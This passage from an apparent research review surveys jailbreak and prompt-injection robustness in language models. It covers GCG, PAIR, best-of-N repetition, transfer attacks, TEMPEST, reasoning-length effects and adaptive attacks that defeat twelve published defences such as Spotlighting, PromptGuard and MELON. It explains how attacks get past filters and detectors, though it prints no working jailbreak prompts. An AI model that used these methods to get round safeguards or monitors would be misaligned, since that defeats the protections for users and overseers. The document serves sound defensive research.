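*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) largely avoids the first problem by expressing an attack's computation as a share of the computation used to pretrain the model. Howe and colleagues tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on sorting texts into two categories. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model nearly every time and a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than a 124-million-parameter one. But larger Qwen2.5 models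 refused harmful requests more reliably under attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

They also trained models on successful attacks. At every size they studied, if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker's success rate rose. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so they suggest that defence could eventually need less computation than attack. None of the models they studied was large enough for that.

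In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that GCG succeeded on 63% of harmful requests to a 0.5-billion-parameter model, 40% of those to a 1-billion-parameter model and 4% of those to OpenAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. The models came from three different developers, so size may not be the main cause of the difference.

### Later training can weaken refusals

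The Allen Institute for AI released a version of Tulu 3 after each stage of training, which makes the model useful for studying how training affects resistance to attack. Every attack succeeded against the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of good answers produced the hardest model to break in the test. The next stages were direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Under all three attacks, the model was easier to break after these stages than after SFT. The success rate of templates rose from 50% after SFT to 67% after DPO and 90% after RLVR.

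The evidence that RLVR made the model even easier to attack after DPO is weaker. GCG needed 521 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk after DPO and 504 after RLVR, a difference within the margin of error. Only template attacks became clearly more effective after RLVR.

Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that rewarding only correct answers made careful refusal less of a priority. They did not test either explanation.

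OLMo 3, a later model from the same institute, shows a similar pattern. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent its released versions harmful requests and recorded one answer to each. In the version that does not write out its reasoning, SFT cut the rate of unsafe answers from 35.4% to 4.8% on one benchmark, but the rate rose to 9.8% in the final model. On a second benchmark, it rose only from 3.0% after SFT to 3.9% in the final model. The study tested how often the model answers harmful requests, so it does not show how much computation an attacker would need.

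DPO does not inevitably cause this damage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model, one trained on ordinary web text at the end of pre-training and the other on safety material. The same DPO stage removed fewer refusals from the safety version, although that version had refused less often before DPO.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that SFT made models more harmful and RLVR left their safety almost unchanged, which is the opposite of the Tulu pattern. The results probably differ because the models in that paper already had guardrails that further training could erode, whereas Tulu's SFT stage taught a base model to refuse. The name of a training stage is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety. A developer would have to test each version, including the last one, which is usually the one it releases.

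### Safety training that helped one kind of attacker

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with extra reinforcement learning for safety. This training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and raised the computation needed to reach 50% risk from 31 to 45 TFLOPs. It had little effect on template attacks. But GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, and GCG now reached 50% risk within ten queries, at 189 TFLOPs, which it had not done against the original model. GCG's success rate also rose on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, from 28% to 63%.

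Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in ordinary language, whereas GCG finds strings that no person would write. That could explain why the training did not help against GCG, but not why GCG became so much more effective. The safety training may have changed how the model answers and so caused the judge to misgrade its answers, but the paper does not examine this.

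Even for PAIR, the comparison depends on how much computation the attacker uses. PAIR succeeded more often against the safety-trained model when the attacker used little computation, and the order reversed only as the attacker used more.

Resistance to one attack predicts resistance to another fairly well across all nine models in the table, if one ranks them by the computation needed to break them and uses success rates to order those that never reached 50% risk. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, is 0.97 between PAIR and templates, 0.82 between GCG and templates, and 0.72 between GCG and PAIR. Model size alone doesn't explain this, because ranking by success rates also gives correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. Nine models from three families are a small sample, but the results somewhat support the idea that robustness is a general property of a model.

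Most of the disagreement comes from Qwen3-4B, which is second hardest to break with GCG but seventh hardest with PAIR. The general ranking is therefore good for telling an untrained model from a well-trained one, but unreliable for deciding whether a particular round of safety training has helped, which developers need to know more often.

The computation needed also varies by kind of harm, which a single score doesn't show. With templates against the safety-trained model, reaching 50% risk took about five times as much computation for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. On JailbreakBench, the largest gap between categories was about threefold. For cybercrime and illegal activities, templates were more efficient against the safety-trained model than against the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect uneven training data, since common safety datasets have over three times as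 many examples of some kinds of harm as of others. Tan and colleagues found a similar gap for OpenAI's open model, where GCG succeeded on 12% of harmful coding requests but 4% of general ones. An attacker usually wants a particular kind of help, so the average computation over all categories may be far from what that attacker needs.

### Borrowing an attack from another model

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still use GCG by making the suffix on an open model. This is called a transfer attack, and Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated it by treating Qwen3-8B as closed. In describing the set-up, they say they made the suffixes on the DPO version of Tulu 3, but they name Qwen2.5 0.5B throughout their results, tables and figures. They almost certainly used the small Qwen model, and the mention of Tulu is probably left over from an earlier plan.

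The borrowed suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. Success rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more searching on the small model would probably not have helped much. In earlier tests by Zou and colleagues, transfer improved early in the search and then declined as the suffix became too specialised to the models that produced it.

Transfer rates vary widely. In 2023, Zou and colleagues made suffixes on Vicuna and another open model, and counted a success if any of several suffixes worked. They succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5, 47% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2, compared with 2%, 8% and 0% for plain requests. Chao and colleagues later tried GCG suffixes from Vicuna on a newer version of GPT-4 and succeeded on only 4% of requests. PAIR's readable prompts, also from Vicuna, succeeded on 27%. In *Closing the Activation-Cone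 Blind Spot* (2026), suffixes made on a Mistral model never worked on Google's Gemma models.

Part of the explanation lies in how models represent harmful requests internally. As a model reads a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", v. Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, while removing it weakens refusals of harmful ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured how far a suffix moves a request away from refusal:

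push = a · v − a′ · v,

where a and a′ are the activations without and with the suffix. They made 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Those with a larger push were more likely to work on requests other than the one they were made for. Whether two requests had similar meanings mattered much less. Suffixes made on a Llama model that was hard to jailbreak also worked better on an easier Qwen model than the other way round.

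In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it worked strongly on the first and the two models were similar. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open models and drew ten answers to each. They measured similarity by checking whether harmless prompts that were close together in one model's activations were also close together in the other's. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. The researchers then trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, and after this training, jailbreaks made on the imitator worked better on the original.

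A closed model's resistance therefore depends partly on which open models resemble it, and its developer does not control that. An attacker can also build a closer match by collecting the closed model's harmless answers, which refusal training does not prevent.

### What the count leaves out

The "never" entries in the table cover only ten queries. GCG usually runs for hundreds of steps, so GCG's low success rates may mostly reflect how early the test stopped. The AI agents in *Claudini* (2026) designed new gradient attacks and tested them with 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per attack, about 750 times the 400 TFLOPs that GCG needed against Qwen2.5 7B. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, their best method succeeded on 80% of requests, while the best existing method succeeded on 48% with the same amount of computation. The ten models are also very small by current standards, and Ehghaghi and colleagues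 leave larger closed models to future work.

Some of the published totals do not fit the paper's formulas. With the stated text lengths, one GCG step against an 8-billion-parameter model should take about 200 TFLOPs, but the table gives only 59 TFLOPs for reaching 50% risk on the Tulu base model. The judge's stated input of around 2,000 tokens would take 32 TFLOPs per query, four times the total reported for breaking the smallest model with templates. The lengths may be in characters rather than tokens, which would roughly fix the second discrepancy but make the first harder to explain. The absolute compute figures are therefore uncertain, but the success rates don't depend on them.

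The results depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each attack stopped at the first answer the judge classified as unsafe, so every extra query added another chance of a false positive. Llama Guard, which Chao and colleagues chose as their judge because it was cautious, wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers in their check. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a model that never complied would still appear broken on 1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52% of requests within ten queries. Plain refusals are easier to judge than the answers in that check, so the real effect is probably smaller.

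In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people check 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. They report that people found only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other automated judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their accuracy also varied with the attack and the target model, which can distort rankings.

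One example that Ehghaghi and colleagues publish contains such an error. PAIR began with a request about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth prompt, the request had become how to share open-source software efficiently. The judge received only the latest prompt and the answer, and classified the answer as unsafe, so the test recorded a success.

The count also excludes human skill. Somebody had to invent the templates, but the table counts only the computation needed to use them. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), which also counted operations, points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would add nothing to the count. A little human effort can also replace a lot of computation. When Zou and colleagues' suffixes failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one member of the team spent 30 seconds rewording each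 request, and nearly all the reworded requests worked.

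## More attempts by the attacker and longer reasoning by the model

An attacker with little skill and no access to a model's weights can still ask again. By the earlier formula for repetition, 1 − (1 − p)^k, an attacker whose tries each succeed independently with probability p reaches a chance t of success after

k = log(1 − t) / log(1 − p)

tries. Even odds take 7 tries when p is 10%, 69 when it is 1% and 693 when it is 0.1%. Training that makes each try ten times less likely to succeed therefore makes the attack about ten times longer, but the attack stays possible unless p reaches zero. The extra length matters a lot to someone typing each message and very little to someone running a script.

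### Why some requests hold out

The formula describes a single request and can be badly wrong if p is an average over many requests. Suppose p is 10% for half of the requests and 0.1% for the other half. The average is about 5%, so the formula predicts that 99% of requests will succeed within 100 tries. The true figure is 55%, because nearly all the easy requests succeed by then but fewer than a tenth of the hard ones do.

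Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success on the leading models of the time. Their program randomly changed a request's spelling and capitalization, sent it, and repeated this until the model gave a harmful answer or the tries ran out. They used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every answer that the automated judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked each one once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and on 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% within 100 tries, at a cost of $9, and on 89% within 10,000.

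With 500 tries each, randomly altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as requests repeated unchanged, depending on the model. But the search rarely found a dependable jailbreak. The successful prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. The attack works mostly because it draws many different answers, one of which is eventually harmful.

For most models, success followed a power law,

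−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b),

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests that are still unbroken. This result is odd at first sight, because the repetition formula implies that the chance of a request surviving falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the chance of every try failing falls exponentially for each request, and that the power law comes from averaging over requests. Let p be the chance that a single try at a request succeeds, and suppose the share of requests with p below x is about C × x^b when x is small. After k tries, most requests with p well above 1/k have succeeded and most with p well below 1/k have not, so the unbroken share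 is roughly proportional to k^(−b). With b at 0.3, ten times as many tries halve the unbroken share. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Every request to it succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve, and the unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

The difficulty of an attack depends partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of tries each one took, and the rank correlations between models were typically 0.6 to 0.8. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how many hard requests the test includes.

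### Predicting what more tries would do

Testing 10,000 tries per request is expensive, so developers would like to predict the result from fewer. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, modelled how p varies between requests with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If U(n) is the share of requests still unbroken after n tries, their prediction for a larger number N is

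U(N) = U(n) × (n / N)^α,

where α comes from fitting the distribution. Using 100 tries to predict the success rate at 1,000, they were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The obvious alternative is to estimate p separately for each request and put it into the repetition formula, which was off by 12 points. That method treats any request that survived 100 tries as having a p of zero, and so as safe forever. For random spelling changes against GPT-4.1 mini, it predicted 77% success. Feng and colleagues' method predicted 89%, and the true figure was 93%.

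An attack that works better on one try may work worse over many. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, beat random spelling changes against GPT-4.1 mini on the first try. Random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth try, and by the thousandth their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who tested only one try per request would not have seen that random changes were the greater threat over many tries.

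In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that success follows a power law. In tests of five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, with up to 10,000 tries per request, the exponent b rose with the number of tries. If this holds generally, power-law forecasts underestimate how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Most of Biroli's tests added random noise to a model's internal representation of the words, which a customer of a closed service cannot do, but altering characters produced the same pattern. Feng and colleagues' small errors suggest that the choice of curve matters little up to 1,000 tries.

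### When a defence fails once in 500 tries

Most defences have a published success rate for single tries, which can be a poor guide to how well they stop repeated ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. SAGE, which tells the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual tries, and a separate Llama Guard classifier stopped 95.6%. Yet with 100 tries per request, attackers got harmful answers to 12 of 100 requests under SAGE and to 10 under the classifier.

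If every request had the same chance of getting through, the repetition formula would give about 18 successes under SAGE and 99 under the classifier. The classifier's failures must therefore have been concentrated in a few requests that got through repeatedly, while SAGE's were rarer but more spread out. Zhang and colleagues attribute SAGE's pattern to its design. The model screens and answers the request in a single, partly random output, so each new try is another chance of a wrong verdict. They recommend a separate screening step with no randomness, but did not measure how much delay it would add or how many requests it would wrongly refuse.

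The formula also applies only if the tries differ from one another. In an early version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 times to a model with its randomness switched off, so they had in effect recorded one try 100 times. Not all the successes were serious, either. Against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B, their strongest attack got some harmful content for 67 of 100 requests, but clearly usable detail for only 24.

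### Attempts that learn from earlier ones

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that, unlike random repetition, adapts to the model's replies. A second model writes invented conversations that lead up to the harmful request, then uses a judge's scores of the answers to write better conversations. The attack had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. Each cell below gives the share of requests for which the attack obtained nearly complete instructions, followed by the share for which it obtained a guide that a novice could follow.

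| Model | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100%; 62% | 100%; 88% | 100%; 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96%; 36% | 100%; 68% | 100%; 90% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76%; 48% | 96%; 78% | 100%; 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40%; 28% | 74%; 46% | 90%; 72% |

A limit of ten attempts would have more than halved the attack's success against gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open models from OpenAI, whether success meant a complete guide or nearly complete instructions. For Qwen3 8B, the limit would have cut the share of requests that produced a complete guide from 94% to 62%, but the attack would still have obtained nearly complete instructions for every request. By the looser measure, the limit would have helped most with the models that were hardest to break.

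Even with feedback, the attack on gpt-oss-120b slowed down as the easy requests ran out. Its success rate was 40% after ten attempts, which corresponds to about 5% per attempt. If all requests were equally difficult, that would give 92% after 50 attempts, but the actual figure was 74%. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attempts beyond the fiftieth bring little benefit, but their own figures for this model suggest otherwise. The share of requests that produced a complete guide rose by 18 percentage points between the 10th and 50th attempts and by 26 points between the 50th and 100th. These figures may be too high because gpt-oss-120b also served as the judge, and every extra attempt gave it another chance to score an answer too highly.

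Early attempts mattered more than later ones in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). One of its attacks, TAP, revises each prompt into several versions and keeps the promising ones. Over half of TAP's successes came at the first step (247 of 477 against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1). The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 involved no revision. One would expect most successes to come early when some requests are easier than others, so TAP's numbers do not show that the models would still refuse the remaining requests after hundreds of tries.

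### The cost of attacking ten models with TEMPEST

TEMPEST is an attack that holds several conversations with a model at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes tactics when the model refuses. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (December 2025), Young ran it against ten models from eight developers, using the same 100 JailbreakBench requests for each. It succeeded on 83.9% of the 1,000 combinations of model and request. The third column below includes queries to the models that wrote the attacks and judged the answers. The last column divides the queries to the target alone by the number of successes.

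| Model | Success rate | All queries | Target queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 893 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 1,392 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 2,619 | 7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 7,624 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 4,170 | 13 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 10,325 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 24,456 | 103 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73% | 24,301 | 109 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 13,063 | 77 |
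| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 8,658 | 67 |

Young oversimplifies in describing the most vulnerable models as needing fewer than 2,500 queries and the resistant ones as needing 13,000 to 24,000. Only two models took fewer than 2,500, and the model with the lowest success rate took 8,658.

Models with the same attack success rate can take very different numbers of queries to break. Attacks succeeded on 99% of requests against both GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek V3.1, but GLM-4.6 took more than three times as many queries per success. Kimi K2 Thinking had the lowest attack success rate, while gpt-oss-120b took the most queries per success.

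That disagreement probably arises because TEMPEST drops conversations that score badly. The attack sent an average of 28 queries per request to Kimi K2 Thinking and about 80 to each of the gpt-oss models. Flat refusals from the start may cause the attack to stop early, so it might have succeeded more often against Kimi K2 Thinking if it had continued for as long as it did against the others.

The success rates are also probably somewhat too high, because DeepSeek V3.1 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. Llama Guard's verdict matched DeepSeek's on 79% of a sample of 500 conversations, and in most of the rest, only DeepSeek labeled the conversation harmful. The experiment cost about $2,400, or just under $3 per success.

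### Giving the model longer to think

The developer can also use more compute by letting the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the attacker's effort and the model's reasoning time separately to see how much of one it took to offset the other.

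Many of the tests used simple maths problems. The prompt contained a marked passage and an instruction to ignore it. The attacker filled this passage with text meant to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7. Depending on the test, the attacker's effort was the length of this text, the number of attempts by an attacking model that learned from its failures, or the number of optimisation steps. More effort raised the success rate, but at any fixed level of effort, longer reasoning usually reduced it towards zero. The same happened in most tests where the attacker planted instructions on a web page. Occasionally a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first, apparently because a model that barely reasoned could not work out what the attacker wanted.

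Longer reasoning helped much less against adaptive attacks that sought harmful information. An attacking model that could reword requests freely succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned. Longer reasoning did help against a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request, so the model could answer without clearly breaking its policy, but the judge still counted the answer as a successful attack. One reworded question about plagiarism produced a general account of how people plagiarise. Some of the measured failures were therefore probably not real ones. But real safety policies contain many such borderline cases, and an attacker can look for them.

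A test with forty human red-teamers gave a result in between. They tried to get forbidden content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts were independent, the chance of success on each one fell from about 9% to about 4%. That doubles the attacker's work, but a persistent person would still succeed in an afternoon. The developer pays for the longer reasoning on every query, including those from honest users.

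### Attacks on the reasoning itself

If a model is safer when it reasons for longer, an attacker can try to make it reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this and made o1-mini much easier to attack, though it worked less well on o1-preview. They point out that a developer could monitor for unusually short reasoning.

At every level but the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. The model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, which an attacker could try to cause on purpose. Longer reasoning helps on average when the developer asks for it, but the length of the reasoning behind a particular answer is weak evidence of whether that answer is safe.

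*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models, forcing them to reason for 100 to 16,000 tokens. With the longest reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from 35% with the shortest. It also kept secrets in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

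The results reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning as well as the final answer. With the longest reasoning, one model's score against injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this by treating each token as a try in the repetition formula. If every token has at least a small chance of being one the attacker wants, the chance that at least one appears rises towards 1 as the reasoning gets longer.

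The harm from sensitive or malicious text appearing in a model's reasoning depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a password succeeds as soon as it appears in reasoning they can read, whereas an injected instruction may appear there only because the model is explaining why it will ignore it. Hiding the reasoning removes much of the problem unless the model can use tools while it reasons, because it may then act on a bad instruction before it reaches a final answer.

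### Whether reasoning still helps

Reasoning seems to help most when a model needs it to recognise an attack. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models had to piece together a harmful request from parts of an often long text. Averaged over texts of different lengths, the share of safe responses rose from 27% at low reasoning effort to 65% at medium and 80% at high. In one breakdown, models failed to notice the harm in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort, while the share of cases where they gave a warning but still complied fell only from 20% to 10%. This may explain why Wu and colleagues saw no benefit for harmful requests, since a plain request for help with a crime takes little thought to recognise.

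The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning made models more robust only if they were already fairly robust, and helped the most robust models most. Model size did not explain the difference. If that is right, longer reasoning widens the gap between well-trained and badly trained models, and a developer cannot use it to make up for weak safety training.

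In Young's TEMPEST test, the attack succeeded on 97% of requests to Kimi K2 but only 42% of those to Kimi K2 Thinking. The developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model with further training, which may explain some of the difference, although Young treats the two as one model with reasoning switched off and on. Fewer attempts do not explain the lower success rate, because TEMPEST sent more than twice as many queries to Kimi K2 Thinking as to Kimi K2. Young also cites studies in which reasoning made models less safe, including one where an attack that tampered with visible reasoning cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. TEMPEST did not target the reasoning, so its results do not show how well Kimi K2 Thinking would withstand such an attack.

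## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who adapt

Researchers who publish a defence often test it only against existing attacks, such as jailbreaks or injected instructions that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the paper at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, in 2026.

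### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates robustness

A fixed list covers only some of the possible attacks, so it can miss easier ones. Developers often build the defence with similar lists, so the measured attack success rate can be far below the real one. A filter trained on a thousand known jailbreaks may recognise those and little else. Partial success is useful in most applications of machine learning, but if a defence stops 95% of attacks, an attacker looks for the other 5% and sends only those. Some researchers run an automated attack such as GCG instead of a list, but usually with little computation and without adjusting it to the defence.

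Research on image recognition had the same problem earlier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that these defences withstood attackers with full access. Seven of them worked by leaving the attacker without a usable gradient, much as flat scores had stalled the first attack on Biggio and colleagues' neural networks. Athalye and colleagues got past six of the seven completely and one partly. Some defences cleaned up an image with a function g before a classifier f read it. If g has no usable slope, the attacker can run it as normal but treat it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient:

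gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x).

This works because g alters the image only slightly. One of the two defences that did not hide the gradient was a form of adversarial training that computed new attacks throughout training. It kept 47% accuracy under attack.

The gap between static and adaptive tests is sometimes smaller than Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best static and best adaptive attacks on each of several defences. On a small Qwen3 model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

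### How the attacks adapted

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores each by how the defended system responds, selects the most promising, and uses them to update how it proposes new ones. They ran this loop in four forms.

The first form follows gradients. They used GCG for this, against only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.

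The second form is reinforcement learning. An attacker model with no safety training receives a description of how the defence works and generates a text. It then receives the response and a score and generates another text, for five rounds in total. After 32 such sessions per target, training makes the attacker model more likely to generate texts like those that scored well.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model rates each result from 1 to 10. These ratings guide the search before any attempt succeeds, which a record of only success or failure could not do. The program keeps a varied pool of the best attempts and stops after 800 queries.

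The last form uses people. More than 500 took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. After each attempt, they could see the target's reasoning and actions and revise their text.

An automated attacker may raise its score without breaking the defence. Against one defence, the attacker model earned a high score by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

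### Results by type of defence

Three of the defences rely on prompts. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office tasks with tools such as email, and some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 28% of the time against Spotlighting and 21% against sandwiching. Their lowest success rate, 1%, was against Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injected instructions. The third defence, RPO, adds an optimised safety prompt to stop jailbreaks. Against RPO, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 98% of harmful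 requests and GCG on 96%.

Three more defences train the model on known attacks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded on every request against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and in every case tested against StruQ, which targets prompt injection. The Meta SecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%.

Four of the defences are filters, separate classifiers that flag suspicious text. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The attacker could see the filter's verdict and confidence, which a deployed service doesn't have to reveal. Protect AI and PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. PromptGuard reduced it only to 72%, although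 the paper describes all the filters as substantially reducing usefulness.

The last two defences depend on something hidden from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. Reinforcement learning got past it and made the protected model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) later bypassed the same detector with a version of GCG. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. Against MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it.

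Some people who developed these defences have also worked on attacks. Nasr's co-authors include Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote the StruQ paper, and Sander Schulhoff, who wrote a guide to prompt sandwiching. Two of the Meta SecAlign researchers later helped develop RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write injections.

The table covers the eight set-ups that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo with all four models. Each cell gives the success rate of a fixed attack, the success rate of the search, and the median number of queries the search needed when it succeeded.

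| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30%; 100%; 13 | 0%; 75%; 58 | 35%; 100%; 14 | 5%; 96%; 37 |
| Spotlighting | 28%; 99%; 14 | 0%; 47%; 73.5 | 28%; 99%; 14 | 1%; 99%; 37 |
| Sandwiching | 21%; 95%; 14 | 0%; 69%; 38 | 25%; 100%; 17 | 4%; 99%; 37 |
| Protect AI | 15%; 90%; 30 | 0%; 81%; 81 | 31%; 94%; 22 | 6%; 94%; 61 |
| PIGuard | 0%; 71%; 46 | 0%; 49%; 82 | 1%; 61%; 45 | 0%; 64%; 93 |
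| PromptGuard | 26%; 94%; 21 | 0%; 75%; 45 | 35%; 99%; 22 | 4%; 95%; 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 28%; 90%; 22 | 0%; 56%; 76 | 33%; 82%; 22 | 4%; 82%; 70 |
| MELON | 0%; 89%; 20 | 0%; 71%; 110 | 23%; 95%; 13 | 0%; 84%; 77 |

### Whether a low static score meant a harder target

Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not to measure how hard it was to break. They gave the attackers large budgets, as cryptographers do. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics cards can break in a day should not count as secure. But the query counts allow a rough test of whether models that score well against weak attacks take more effort to break.

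The fixed attack never worked against 12 of the 32 combinations in the table, but the search succeeded against them in 47% to 89% of scenarios. The search typically needed about 75 queries against these 12, compared with about 16 against combinations where the fixed attack succeeded at least 20% of the time. The fixed attack's results therefore put the combinations in roughly the right order but made the strongest ones look much safer than they were. Eight of the 12 involve GPT-5 Mini, so the pattern mostly reflects differences between models rather than between defences.

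Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training against injections, which raised the median number of attack queries from 14 to 37. Nasr and colleagues conclude that this training provides essentially no protection. That is fair if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system, since a script can send 37 queries in minutes. But an attacker who has to plant a text in somebody's inbox without seeing how the agent reacts may get only one try.

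They also write that the prompting defences made no model more robust. With GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance in a test of 80 scenarios. They expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but did not test this.

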